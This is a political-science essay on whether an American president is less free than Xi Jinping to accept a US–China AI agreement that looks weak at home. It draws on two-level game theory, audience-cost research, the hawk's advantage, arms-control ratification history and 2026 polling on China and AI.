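# Whether democratic leaders are less free than autocrats to accept AI agreements that look weak at home

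## The argument and the ideas needed to test it

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, so an agreement to restrain the technology would mean little without both. Voters, Congress and the president's party can punish an American president for signing one, while Xi Jinping, who heads China's ruling Communist Party, faces no contested election and no opposition press. Many observers conclude that a president is less free than Xi to accept an AI agreement that looks weak at home.

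An agreement between the United States and China could cap the computing power that each country's companies may use to train an AI model, and let each government check that the other was keeping to the cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of an agreement at least as ambitious, in which the two governments lead a coalition that stops AI from advancing towards superintelligence (systems far more capable than people) and each verifies the other's compliance. An American president who wanted such a deal as a treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, and critics would spend the months before the vote saying that America had surrendered its lead. Xi Jinping would have to persuade far fewer people, and censors could delete everyone else's objections.

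### Five premises

The reasoning behind this contrast runs as follows:

1. Audiences in democracies punish leaders for deals that look weak.
2. American audiences are hawkish on China and on AI.
3. One-party leaders face no comparable punishment.
4. So American politics is the tighter limit on an AI deal between the two countries.
5. So such deals will be shallow or short-lived.

"Audience" means the people at home who can punish a leader for a foreign-policy choice. In the United States, they include voters, legislators and party factions. In China, they would be generals and fellow party leaders, if anyone can punish the leader at all. Political scientists use "audience cost" to mean the support a leader loses by making a public threat or commitment and then backing down. Premise 1 covers more than audience costs, because a president who made no earlier threat or commitment can still lose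 support over a deal that looks weak.

Writers usually make only part of the argument. Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, gave one version in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026), after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced a promise to cooperate on AI "guardrails". She expects Washington to enter AI talks "carrying the pressures of a contested democratic debate" and Beijing to arrive with a more unified position. American courts, companies, journalists and local communities all influence AI policy. In China the state sets the direction and punishes dissent. When the law professor Lao Dongyan warned about surveillance and a national cyber identity scheme, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Wang cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69 percent of Chinese respondents, against 35 percent of Americans, said that AI's benefits outweigh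 its risks, and she warns against reading the Chinese figure as consent.

Her article supports premise 3 more than premise 2. The American pressures she lists come from unions worried about jobs, parents worried about chatbots and campaigners against data centres. These groups distrust AI, but nothing in her account shows that they are hawkish on China, and some might welcome a treaty that slowed the industry down.

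Other commentators compare the two leaders' political calendars. Al Majalla's *US-China summit* (2026), published as the May meeting opened, described two "political clocks". Trump's ran to the midterm elections of November 2026, which could hand the House of Representatives to the Democrats and revive the prospect of impeachment. Xi's ran to the Party Congress of autumn 2027, which the magazine expected to confirm him for a fourth term. It added that having more time did not necessarily put Beijing in the stronger position. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) named the same two dates as the main near-term risks to détente and put the greater risk on the American side. Chatham House's *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it* (2026) drew the contrast less sharply. Trump had inflation and an unpopular war to contend with, while Xi had debt, deflation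 and an ageing population. That is a fair correction, but Premise 3 fails only if some group in China can use the economic trouble against Xi.

The usual evidence for premise 2 concerns elites. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* describes cooperation with China as "anathema" to many people in the American AI industry and government, and finds Chinese leaders more open to sharing what they have learned. In Beijing, Trump took a warmer tone, welcoming Chinese students and shrugging off espionage as something both sides do. This "shocked his political base", according to The Star's *Trump's China thaw faces resistance from Congress and his own administration* (2026). That reaction doesn't show whether any of his supporters punished him by withdrawing their support.

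Premise 5 has a rival explanation that does not involve audiences, so even if AI deals turn out shallow, hawkish voters may have had little to do with it. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that in both countries the people who know how to test advanced AI models often lack authority, while the officials with authority lack the expertise. Talks can therefore fail to become a lasting process even when both leaders endorse them.

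### The two-level game

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) gave the standard picture of a leader caught between a foreign government and an audience at home, and called it a two-level game. The leader sits at two tables, one with the foreign counterpart and the other with legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers. A move that makes sense at one table can be ruinous at the other, and the leader cannot play the two games separately, because people at home will judge the text agreed abroad.

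Their judgement is part of what Putnam called ratification, by which he meant any domestic approval that a deal needs to take effect and survive, whether or not anyone holds a vote. The Senate's two-thirds vote on treaties is a formal example. In Putnam's sense, labour unions also refuse to ratify an austerity programme when they refuse to cooperate with it. The American public likewise refused to ratify the Reagan administration's arms-for-hostages dealings with Iran, and the negotiations collapsed when news of them came out. The broad definition matters for AI because a president can avoid the Senate vote by making an international deal as an executive agreement, but Congress can still legislate against it, agencies can delay carrying it out, and a later president can drop it.

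Ratification need not be democratic either. Putnam's example is Japan in 1930, where the prevailing reading of the constitution gave the military a special say over the London Naval Treaty. Who has such a say depends partly on the leader's winning coalition, the group whose support the leader needs to stay in office. The term comes from selectorate theory, an account of how leaders keep power. Although democratic leaders in this theory typically depend on large coalitions and autocrats on small ones, even a small coalition can reject an agreement.

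A side's win-set is all the deals its domestic audience would approve. An agreement can last only if it falls inside both sides' win-sets, so anything that shrinks either one makes agreement less likely. A high voting threshold shrinks a win-set. People also accept fewer deals when they have little to lose if the talks collapse, as is the case for an American who thinks AI is fairly safe and the American lead is secure. Putnam thought that the separation of powers constrained American negotiators more tightly than their counterparts in many other countries, and that it made foreign governments warier of dealing with them. A president may sign in good faith and then be unable to deliver, which Putnam called involuntary defection. By his reasoning, dictators have more room to agree, but they are less believable when they say their people would reject a deal.

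### An example in numbers

Suppose AI agreements fall on a scale from 0, which gives Washington everything it wants, to 100, which gives Beijing everything it wants. Beijing will accept any deal at 30 or above. Some such floor is realistic. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place. The US president would accept any deal up to 60. If the two leaders could settle the matter alone, they could agree on any deal from 30 to 60.

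If the president also needs the approval of a domestic audience that accepts nothing above 35, the possible deals shrink to those between 30 and 35, a sixth of the original range. A deal at 50, which both leaders would have signed, is no longer possible.

| Who has a say | What they accept | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing and the president | 30 or more; up to 60 | 30–60 |
| The same two and the American audience | As above; up to 35 | 30–35 |
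| The same three, with a tougher Chinese audience | Beijing's floor rises to 40 | None |

The bottom row shows why premise 3 matters. If generals or party elders could push Xi's floor from 30 to 40, the talks would fail even though nothing had changed in America. There is some evidence of disagreement inside the Chinese system. One contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum hosted at Stanford, describes Chinese security hawks who distrust American chips and an internal debate that slowed purchases of them. But this doesn't show that the hawks could punish Xi for overruling them.

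The deals that survive in the second row are also close to what Washington wanted from the start. Putnam took this point from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that a negotiator who visibly cannot concede may get better terms but risks getting no deal. A popular president can win domestic support for more agreements, so a foreign counterpart has reason to want the president to be popular. Carnegie's analysts made this argument about 2026, saying that Xi needed a politically strong Trump for a détente run by the two leaders to work.

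Premise 4 requires the American audience's limit to be the one that binds, and it might not be. In Putnam's account, the negotiator can also veto a deal. He writes that perhaps 80 percent of the American public and of the Senate would have accepted the Versailles Treaty in 1919 with certain reservations, which Britain and France could accept, but that Woodrow Wilson refused. If the president's own limit in the example were 20 instead of 60, no deal would be possible, whatever voters thought.

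Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 suggest a low number. *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026) recounts that he told the United Nations in September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, and that after meeting Xi he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". About a week later he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He may have been expressing his own view or speaking with his supporters in mind. It is hard for outsiders to tell which, and only the second would support premise 4.

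Using a single line from 0 to 100 also assumes that all Americans want the lowest number they can get and differ only over how much to risk for it. Putnam called issues of this sort, which set hawks against doves, homogeneous. On other issues, people want different things. Some Americans opposed the Versailles Treaty because it was too harsh on Germany, others because it was too lenient. AI may well be one of these issues. A union or a parents' group that fears the technology would see a cap that binds American companies as a benefit of the deal, while a China hawk would see it as a drawback. Putnam argued that such divisions can make a foreign agreement easier to reach, because a leader can assemble support from people who like different parts of it.

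### Bad deals, concessions and deals that look weak

Critics who call an agreement weak may mean that it is bad, that it concedes something, or only that it looks weak. A bad agreement leaves the country worse off than no agreement would. A concession gives up something the country values, and nearly every agreement requires one. An agreement looks weak if the domestic audience takes it as a sign that the leader lacked resolve or was outplayed.

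In the numerical example, suppose that having no agreement would be as bad for the United States as a deal at 70. Every deal between 35 and 60 then concedes a fair amount to Beijing, leaves Americans better off than they would be without it, and fails at home. The five premises are about these deals. A deal at 80 would be worse than no agreement, so an audience that blocked it would help the country. A bad deal can also look strong. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* judges China's record of keeping its arms control commitments to be poor. If that is right, an agreement full of large Chinese promises could look tough when signed and still be bad.

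The AI measures under discussion between the United States and China can each look weak for a different reason. The mildest is the incident channel, a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents, which the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026 (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). It requires almost nothing of the United States, but it can look empty. Prescott suggests that it may amount to the US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier picking up their phones. Earlier talks add to that impression, since the Americans brought technical experts to the first official AI dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, while the Chinese brought foreign policy officials, and a separate Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary says that the meeting made no meaningful progress. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* raises almost the opposite worry, that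 useful talks will drift into binding limits that hurt whichever side honours them, and the institute recommends talking without signing anything.

Other countries cannot easily tell whether a government keeps humans in control of its weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the main achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Satellite images that reveal the number of missile silos cannot show whether an officer or a program approved a strike. Because compliance and cheating look the same from abroad, an opponent can always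 say that America will keep its word and China will not, and the president will have little evidence to offer in reply. This is true even if the agreement only requires American forces to do what they were already doing.

Chip sales are politically awkward because they are easy to see. In December 2025 Trump said that the American company Nvidia could sell its H200 chips, which developers use to train and run AI models, to China. This was a decision by one government rather than a treaty, but critics judged it as if it were a deal. The National Interest (2025) complained that Washington was "getting little in return". Quartz reported that senators from both parties introduced the SAFE Chips Act, a bill to ban such exports for 30 months. The House later advanced more than a dozen other export control bills, which The Wire China read as frustration with the administration. Critics in Washington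 objected before any chips were delivered, and months after the announcement no H200 chips had reportedly reached China, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

A cap on computing power would be a real concession by the United States. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and suggests that each state's incentive to sign may depend sensitively on that gap. Under a common cap, the country behind could keep advancing until it reached the limit, while the country ahead would have to stop. In exchange, the United States would get a lower chance of disaster, but a president could not show voters that the agreement had prevented one.

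One way round this is to limit China more than the United States. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants talks to aim for "some constraints" on China's development of AI and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Those terms would be easier to defend in Congress, but they would offer China little, quite possibly less than Beijing would accept. According to Al Majalla, the Chinese government regards any AI safety framework as arms control and wants one that loosens American export controls while leaving Chinese models free to advance.

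## How voters judge a leader who compromises with a rival

According to premise 1, audiences in democracies punish leaders for deals that look weak. Most research on how voters punish leaders over foreign policy is about empty threats, so it provides only indirect evidence about deals.

### Empty threats

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis between two states as a war of attrition, a contest that lasts until one side backs down or attacks. At each moment, both leaders choose whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers a penalty at home, called an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on.

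Fearon thought that this political penalty helped democracies. A leader who will be punished at home for retreating has a reason not to bluff, so an opponent can infer from a public threat that the leader probably means it. Making the threat can also change the leader's own choice. If the penalty for retreating is severe enough, the leader may prefer to fight, even over something that was not worth a war before. Fearon expected leaders who answer to voters to benefit most from both effects, and democracies therefore to get their way more often in crises.

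Fearon thus saw the punishment as an advantage in a confrontation, while under premise 1 it is a handicap in negotiations. Both claims can be true because they concern different losses. Fearon separated the loss from conceding whatever is in dispute, which a leader suffers whenever the concession comes, from the further losses that build up during a crisis, which include audience costs. A president who accepted a cap on computing power would mostly suffer the first kind. The president would also face an audience cost only after, for example, threatening to cut off all chip sales until China accepted a lower cap and then signing without getting it.

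Voters might also punish a leader for breaking a promise. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* argues that if voters value consistency, they should punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it, as well as one who threatens to join and then stays out. By the same reasoning, a president who had vowed never to let foreigners limit American AI would lose extra support for signing any limit, however good the terms. Trump came close to such a vow at the United Nations in September 2026.

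*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) measures audience costs with experiments embedded in public opinion surveys. Respondents read about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version the American president stays out, and in another the president threatens to intervene but does not. Each respondent read a randomly assigned version, so the difference in approval between the groups measures the cost of the empty threat.

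Tomz found a political penalty for backing down across a wide range of conditions, and it increased with the level of escalation. Respondents who disapproved tended to mention the president's inconsistency, damaged credibility or incompetence. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out that the penalty rose when the country backed down after fighting had begun, but that Tomz had no evidence that a president could raise it beforehand with a display of force. This fits poorly with Fearon's account, in which leaders signal their resolve by raising the penalty step by step.

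An empty threat also gives voters two things to dislike, the threat itself and the failure to carry it out. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) call the punishment for threatening force a belligerence cost. Comparing an empty threat with staying out measures this cost and the punishment for inconsistency together. In an invented example, if disapproval is 15 points higher after the empty threat, and 6 of those points come from people who did not want the president to threaten anyone, only 9 points are punishment for inconsistency. Kertzer and Brutger designed an experiment to separate the two costs and concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency. They also found that the balance between the two costs varied a good deal with the kind of voters a leader depends on.

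Some Americans punish leaders for being tough, and this belligerence cost counts against a simple reading of premise 1. A president who threatened China over AI would lose a few supporters, and might win some of them back by negotiating.

Even the punishment for inconsistency may have little to do with foreign policy. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) argues that survey respondents dislike inconsistent politicians in every field. If so, respondents in an experiment will disapprove of an inconsistent president whether or not they care about the country's reputation abroad.

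### Looking for audience costs in real crises

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 for audience costs and found hardly any. They focused on cases that Fearon's theory should explain easily, above all the Suez crisis of 1956, which involved a clear ultimatum. Britain backed down, and they class Suez as a case in which the public did not punish the leader for doing so. They found no clear case of a public that had opposed military action but still punished its leader for not carrying out a threat, which would be the best evidence for the theory.

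One of their explanations is that leaders seldom make threats they cannot escape. An older study of twentieth-century crises, by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, found no threat that committed a leader to anything new. Warnings of unspecified "grave consequences" were much more common. Leaders can also say that circumstances have changed. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua when it realised that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there. In a survey experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, audience costs shrank dramatically when the president could point to new information. A president who had sworn to accept no limits on AI could likewise point to a serious accident or the release of an alarming model.

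Defenders of the theory reply that historical cases are a poor test of it, because leaders who would be punished heavily for an empty threat do not make one. The heavier the punishment, the less often anybody will see it happen. Snyder and Borghard answer that this goes too far. A threat commits a leader only if the leader runs some risk of punishment, and leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, so historians can look at what happened to them. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) addresses the problem by using statistics to estimate audience costs from a model of how crises escalate, in which leaders take the audience cost of backing down into account when they decide what to do.

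The dispute matters less for premise 1 than for Fearon's theory. Snyder and Borghard do not dispute that leaders may lose support for weak policies when the public is hawkish. In the cases they studied, people cared about the substance of the policy and about national honour, whether or not the leader had made a threat. If that is right, a president could lose support over an AI deal that looked like a surrender, even without breaking their word, but would lose little if voters liked its terms.

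### Cooperation with a rival

Michael Colaresi's *When Doves Cry* (2004) examines whether leaders lose office after cooperating with a rival that does not cooperate in return. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) cites it as evidence that leaders who seem to "over-cooperate" face punishment at home. Because Colaresi studied leaders who actually lost or kept power, his evidence is harder to dismiss than survey answers. An agreement in which both countries accept the same limits is a different case, at least as long as voters believe the other country is keeping to it, and with AI they may have no way of knowing whether it is.

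Voters accept some compromises. In *A Preference for War*, Gottfried and Trager ran a survey experiment on how Americans judge a president who settles, or fights over, a dispute with another country. In certain conflicts, approval followed a rule of thumb about fairness, so a president who wanted to be popular would prefer an equal division and would gamble on war if offered less. Aggressive talk from the foreign leader made compromise less valuable to the president and war more valuable. People could argue over whether an AI agreement is fair, because a common cap on computing power would set equal limits but require the leading country to give up more.

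Voters may also judge a deal by who signs it. A hawk is a leader known for favouring toughness towards rivals, and a dove is one known for favouring conciliation. The hawk's advantage is the claim that hawks lose less support than doves for making peace. People usually express it with the saying "only Nixon could go to China".

Richard Nixon had been a fervent anti-communist and a critic of the Chinese government before he visited Beijing in February 1972. Americans had been intensely hostile to the Chinese communists for two decades, yet Crean (2017) describes public euphoria when Nixon announced the trip in July 1971. Mao Zedong told Nixon that he "preferred rightists" because they could do what the left only talked about.

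Nixon had more than his reputation to help him. Crean's history also covers officials, at first in the middle ranks, who had worked to change the assumptions behind the old China policy before they tried to change the policy itself. Coyer, in a thesis on 1969 to 1980, adds that historians of the opening to China had concentrated on the executive branch and ignored Congress's role. One successful trip cannot show how a dove would have done in Nixon's place.

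### What voters can infer from a signature

The argument that hawks have an advantage in compromising with a rival rests on the fact that most voters lack the president's intelligence reports and expert advice. They cannot easily tell whether a deal is good, but they can consider what kind of president would sign it.

Suppose that 200 deals with China are possible, of which 100 would be good for the United States and 100 would be bad. A hawkish president would sign 80 of the good deals and 10 of the bad ones, so a deal the hawk signs has an 89 percent chance (80/90) of being good. A dovish president would sign 95 of the good deals and 70 of the bad ones, so a deal the dove signs has a 58 percent chance (95/165) of being good.

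Even if a hawk and a dove signed deals with identical text, a voter who knew only who had signed each one would be right to trust the hawk's more. This voter need not be hawkish or care about looking strong.

The gap depends on how much voters trust the rival to begin with:

| Share of possible deals that are good | Good if the hawk signs | Good if the dove signs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 84% | 13 points |
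| 50% | 89% | 58% | 31 points |
| 20% | 67% | 25% | 41 points |

If voters think most deals with China would be good, almost any leader can sign one. But voters who think most would be bad have reason to reject a dove's deal and accept a hawk's.

A hawk can also lose the advantage if voters come to believe that he or she wants a deal for some other reason, such as a trade bargain or a place in history. If they think the hawk would now sign half of the bad deals, the probability that a signed deal is good falls from 89 percent to 62 percent, only a little above the dove's. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) makes the related point that if leaders often acted against type, the words "hawk" and "dove" would lose their meaning.

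In the example, the country misses more good agreements under the hawk, who signs only 80 of the 100 good deals, than under the dove, who signs 95. Hawks often don't want peace, even though they can win support for it at home more easily than the doves who do. In *The Politics of Risking Peace* (2005), Kenneth Schultz examined which of them is more likely to make peace. As Goldfien reports, Schultz noted that a leader from a hawkish party has an electoral reason to pursue diplomacy, because it moves that leader towards the centre, where the median voter is. A dove who seeks peace moves away from the centre and confirms opponents' criticism. Goldfien also cites James Kim's finding that dovish presidents may wait to approach a rival until they are comfortably ahead in the polls. If doves choose safe moments, the historical record will make conciliation look less politically dangerous for them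 than it is.

### Testing the hawk's advantage

Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, used survey experiments to avoid this problem. In one of them, described in Mattes and Weeks (2018), they surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 Americans in April and May 2017 about a fictional president in 2027, named Richards. They randomly assigned whether respondents read about a hawk or a dove, and a Democrat or a Republican.

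Respondents read that relations with the rival, China, were very tense and that the Arctic was a flashpoint. Half then read that Richards had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises there, and the other half read that he had left things as they were. They said whether they approved of how he was doing his job. They then learned either that China had responded with friendship or that it had taken advantage of the gesture, and answered again.

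Conciliation raised disapproval of both presidents compared with leaving things alone, by 35 percentage points for the dove and 12 for the hawk, which gave the hawk a 23-point advantage. When China took advantage of the gesture, respondents punished both presidents, but the dove significantly more. When China responded well, they still punished the dove but rewarded the hawk, the only time in the experiment that a president became more popular.

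Respondents gave the hawk more credit for two reasons. They were more confident that conciliation was in the national interest when a hawk pursued it, as one would expect from the example with 200 deals. They also thought a hawk who tried it must be a moderate, which is close to Schultz's point about the centre.

These results are the most direct evidence for premise 1, since they concern a leader who conciliates China. But Richards removed troops and got nothing in return at the time, whereas a president who signed an AI agreement could point to what China had promised. The penalty for such a deal might well be smaller than 35 or 12 points. The respondents also heard no one else's opinion of the decision. In a real dispute over an AI treaty, senators, generals and company executives would tell voters what to think of it, and the president would respond.

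### The price of a treaty

Kreps and colleagues studied the people whose opinion decides the fate of a treaty, and their question was what a dove has to pay to get one through the Senate. In their model, each politician weighs military spending against everything else the country could do with the money. If *m* is the share of its resources that the country spends on its forces, and *r* is the rival's share, the value a politician sees in the situation is:

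U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + r)

The term 1 − *m* is what remains for other purposes. The fraction is the country's share of whatever the two states are competing for, and *g* is the weight the politician gives to that share, which is high for hawks. For any given *r*, the politician's ideal level of spending is √(g × r) − r.

If the rival spends 0.2 and the country spends 0.3, a politician with *g* = 1.25 thinks the country's spending is exactly right and would cut it only if the rival also cut. A politician with *g* = 0.8 would prefer to spend 0.2 and would cut even if the rival changed nothing. If the second politician becomes president and signs an arms control treaty, senators will find it hard to tell whether the president signed because the rival can be trusted or because the president wanted the cuts anyway.

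In the model, the president and a legislator who specialises in defence know whether the rival will keep its word, but the senator whose vote decides the matter does not. A sufficiently hawkish president can convince the senator by signing the agreement, since such a president would not accept cuts that the rival was going to exploit. An even more hawkish president will sign nothing, because no offer that the rival would accept is good enough. A strongly dovish president needs the specialist's endorsement to convince the senator.

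Defence specialists in Congress tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues, so they can ask for something in return for supporting a treaty. Kreps and colleagues call this the ratification premium, and it usually takes the form of more military effort in areas that the treaty does not cover. Other senators can trust the endorsement even if they know that the president made concessions to get it. A specialist would demand much more to support a treaty that the rival was going to break, so a moderate demand is a sign that the treaty is safe. Kreps and colleagues write that Hubert Humphrey could also have gone to China if he had beaten Nixon in the 1968 election, but that he would have had to make larger concessions.

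The 200 deals show how much an endorsement can help a dove. The dove signs 95 good deals and 70 bad ones. Suppose a hawkish senator examines them independently and endorses 80 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. That leaves 76 good deals and 7 bad ones, so a deal they both support has a 92 percent probability of being good, which matches the probability for a deal the hawk signs. In exchange, the dove has to give the senator whatever the senator wanted, and loses the 19 good deals that the senator would not support.

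Kreps and colleagues list fifteen major arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow since 1945. Republican presidents signed nine. The Senate approved all nine, and never with more than six votes against. Democrats signed six. The Senate approved four of them and rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, and Jimmy Carter withdrew the sixth. With so few treaties, the difference in the rate of approval is not statistically significant. Two of the Republican treaties, signed in the 1970s to limit nuclear tests, also waited until 1990 for a vote. The three authors therefore compare what presidents had to give:

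| Treaty | President | Senate vote | What the president offered at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | 88–2 | Comparatively little |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | None; withdrawn in 1980 | Higher defence spending |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush, Republican | 94–0 | Comparatively little |
| New START, 2010 | Barack Obama, Democrat | 71–26 | A major modernisation of nuclear weapons |

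The contrast probably oversimplifies Nixon's case slightly. Defense One's *Nukes, the New Congress, and the Lost Art of Political Compromise* (2018) recalls that supporters of arms control in Congress voted, despite misgivings, for new strategic weapons programmes after the SALT agreements, and felt they had got the worse deal. Hawkish presidents may not need to make concessions to win votes for a treaty, but arms control under them can still come with an arms build-up.

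SALT II, the second treaty from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, shows how a deal can become too politically damaging to pursue. Carter took office hoping to cooperate with the Soviet Union whenever possible, and public approval of his Soviet policy fell as he tried. He still came close to winning ratification by agreeing to more defence spending. Then a series of crises, including the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, changed what Americans thought of Moscow, and he withdrew the treaty from the Senate. In the table of 200 deals, the treaty moved from the middle row towards the bottom one. After these crises, even a hawk's signature would have reassured voters less, but the loss was greater for a dove like Carter, whose signature lost most of its value.

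Obama got the Senate to approve New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, but in exchange he agreed to new missiles, submarines and bombers. According to *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019), he also delayed the vote until after the November 2010 midterm elections, which made it politically safer for a few moderate Republicans to support the treaty. Even so, only 32 percent of the Republican senators who voted were in favour.

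Voters played little part in the ratification of New START. In a Pew survey just before the Senate vote, most Americans supported the treaty, but 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it. The people who could punish Obama were a group of senators, who wanted more in return for their votes. *Brakeman or booster*, an analysis of 24 American decisions on arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021, finds that the strength of conservative treaty sceptics in the Senate was among the factors behind the decline of arms control after the Cold War.

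Paying for senators' support does not always work. Before the vote on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, its supporters had agreed to generous funding for the nuclear laboratories, but Senate Republicans defeated the treaty anyway, with only 7 percent of them voting in favour. Kreps and colleagues expect political polarisation to force Democratic presidents to offer more and settle for smaller arms cuts. These presidents have a growing incentive to bypass the Senate through executive agreements.

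A president who needed votes for a cap on AI could try to win them the same way, by offering tighter export controls or more money for military AI. This might be harder than it was with nuclear weapons. Moscow does not seem to have objected to the extra defence spending that Carter and Obama offered their critics. But chips bought for uses the agreement does not cover could also train the models it does cover, so Beijing would have good reason to object.

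### Democracy or reputation

Any American president who conciliates China loses some support. In Mattes and Weeks's experiment, a hawkish president lost 12 points at first and a dovish one lost 35, so about a third of the dove's penalty came from conciliation itself and two-thirds from the dove's reputation. These proportions come from one scenario in one country, so they cannot show whether voters in other democracies would react the same way, or how democracies compare with other political systems.

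Goldfien argues that the hawk's advantage exists only where voters can remove the leader. A leader who faces no elections does not need to convince the public, so a dovish reputation does no harm. Some autocrats answer to generals or senior party members, but these people usually know a good deal about foreign affairs, and the leader sometimes depends on them for information. They can therefore judge a deal for themselves instead of guessing its merits from who signed it. Goldfien concludes that hawks are best placed to end a rivalry in democracies and doves in autocracies.

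Goldfien's main example is the end of the Cold War. Jimmy Carter feared being called "soft on communism". Ronald Reagan, who had made his name by attacking détente, could negotiate with Moscow, and approval of his Soviet policy surged when he did. Mikhail Gorbachev, a dove, removed hardliners such as the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, without much concern for how it would look to the Soviet public. Goldfien finds the same pairing of an elected hawk and an unelected dove in Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat, who made peace between Israel and Egypt in the late 1970s. Because the rivals made peace in both cases, the cases can illustrate the theory better than they can test it. Similar pairs that failed to make peace would be as informative.

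If Goldfien is right, elected leaders face this problem because they answer to voters who know less than they do and who reasonably consider a leader's reputation when deciding whether to trust them. A president with a dovish reputation is then much less free than an autocrat to sign an AI deal that looks weak. The difference is smaller for a hawk and could disappear if the deal visibly succeeded, since the only president who gained support in Mattes and Weeks's experiment was a hawk whose gesture China had returned. An AI agreement may not bring the same gain, because voters in the experiment learned how China had responded, while American voters might never find out whether China was keeping to a limit on AI.

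## American voters, Congress and party hawks on China and AI

Premise 2 is that American audiences are hawkish on China and AI. In 2026 this was truer of much of Congress and the administration than of voters, most of whom wanted cooperation with China and slower progress in AI.

### What voters want from China

Americans still dislike China, though less than they did two years ago. In July 2026, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank, asked Americans to rate China from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive). The average was 39, up from 26 in 2024 (Kafura 2026, *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*). Given a choice of policies, 57 percent preferred friendly cooperation and engagement with China, and 40 percent preferred actively limiting the growth of its power. Pew used a similar scale with 1,168 adults in mid-September, just before Xi's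 visit to Washington. *Americans’ views of China have warmed in recent years* (Clancy 2026) describes feelings as warmer than in 2021 but still mostly cold.

Republicans disagree about China. In the Chicago Council's survey, 63 percent of those who identify with Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement wanted to limit China's power, while 57 percent of other Republicans preferred cooperation. MAGA supporters make up 61 percent of Republicans, so the figures imply that at most about 55 percent of the whole party wanted to limit China's power. The survey took place two months after Trump's friendly visit to Beijing, but a majority of his most loyal voters still favored limiting China.

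Even Americans with hawkish views on China may want a deal. In early May 2026 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans for the American Compass AI and China Survey (2026). American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants to ban sales of advanced AI chips to China, classed 39 percent of respondents as "China Hawks" because they called China a rival or an adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip exports. YouGov also asked whether Trump should seek a deal with Xi to increase economic cooperation, or take a hard line that would separate the two economies further. Respondents preferred a deal by 66 percent to 12, and the hawks did by 55 to 24.

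They were much less willing to sell chips. YouGov gave respondents arguments on both sides and asked two questions so that they could choose a middle course. Fifty-eight percent wanted to ban all sales of AI chips to China, 33 percent would sell only the less advanced ones, and 9 percent would sell the best. Chips are what Beijing most wants from an AI agreement, so a president who offered them in exchange for Chinese promises about safety would be conceding something most voters want to withhold.

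### Slower AI, even at some cost to the race

Voters are not hawkish about AI in the sense of wanting it built as fast as possible. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, conducted on 24–28 September 2026. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

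In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adults chose among four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The poll also found that 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

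None of those questions reminded people that China might pull ahead. When pollsters mention it, the answers depend on how they put the choice:

- In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose care, as Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports.
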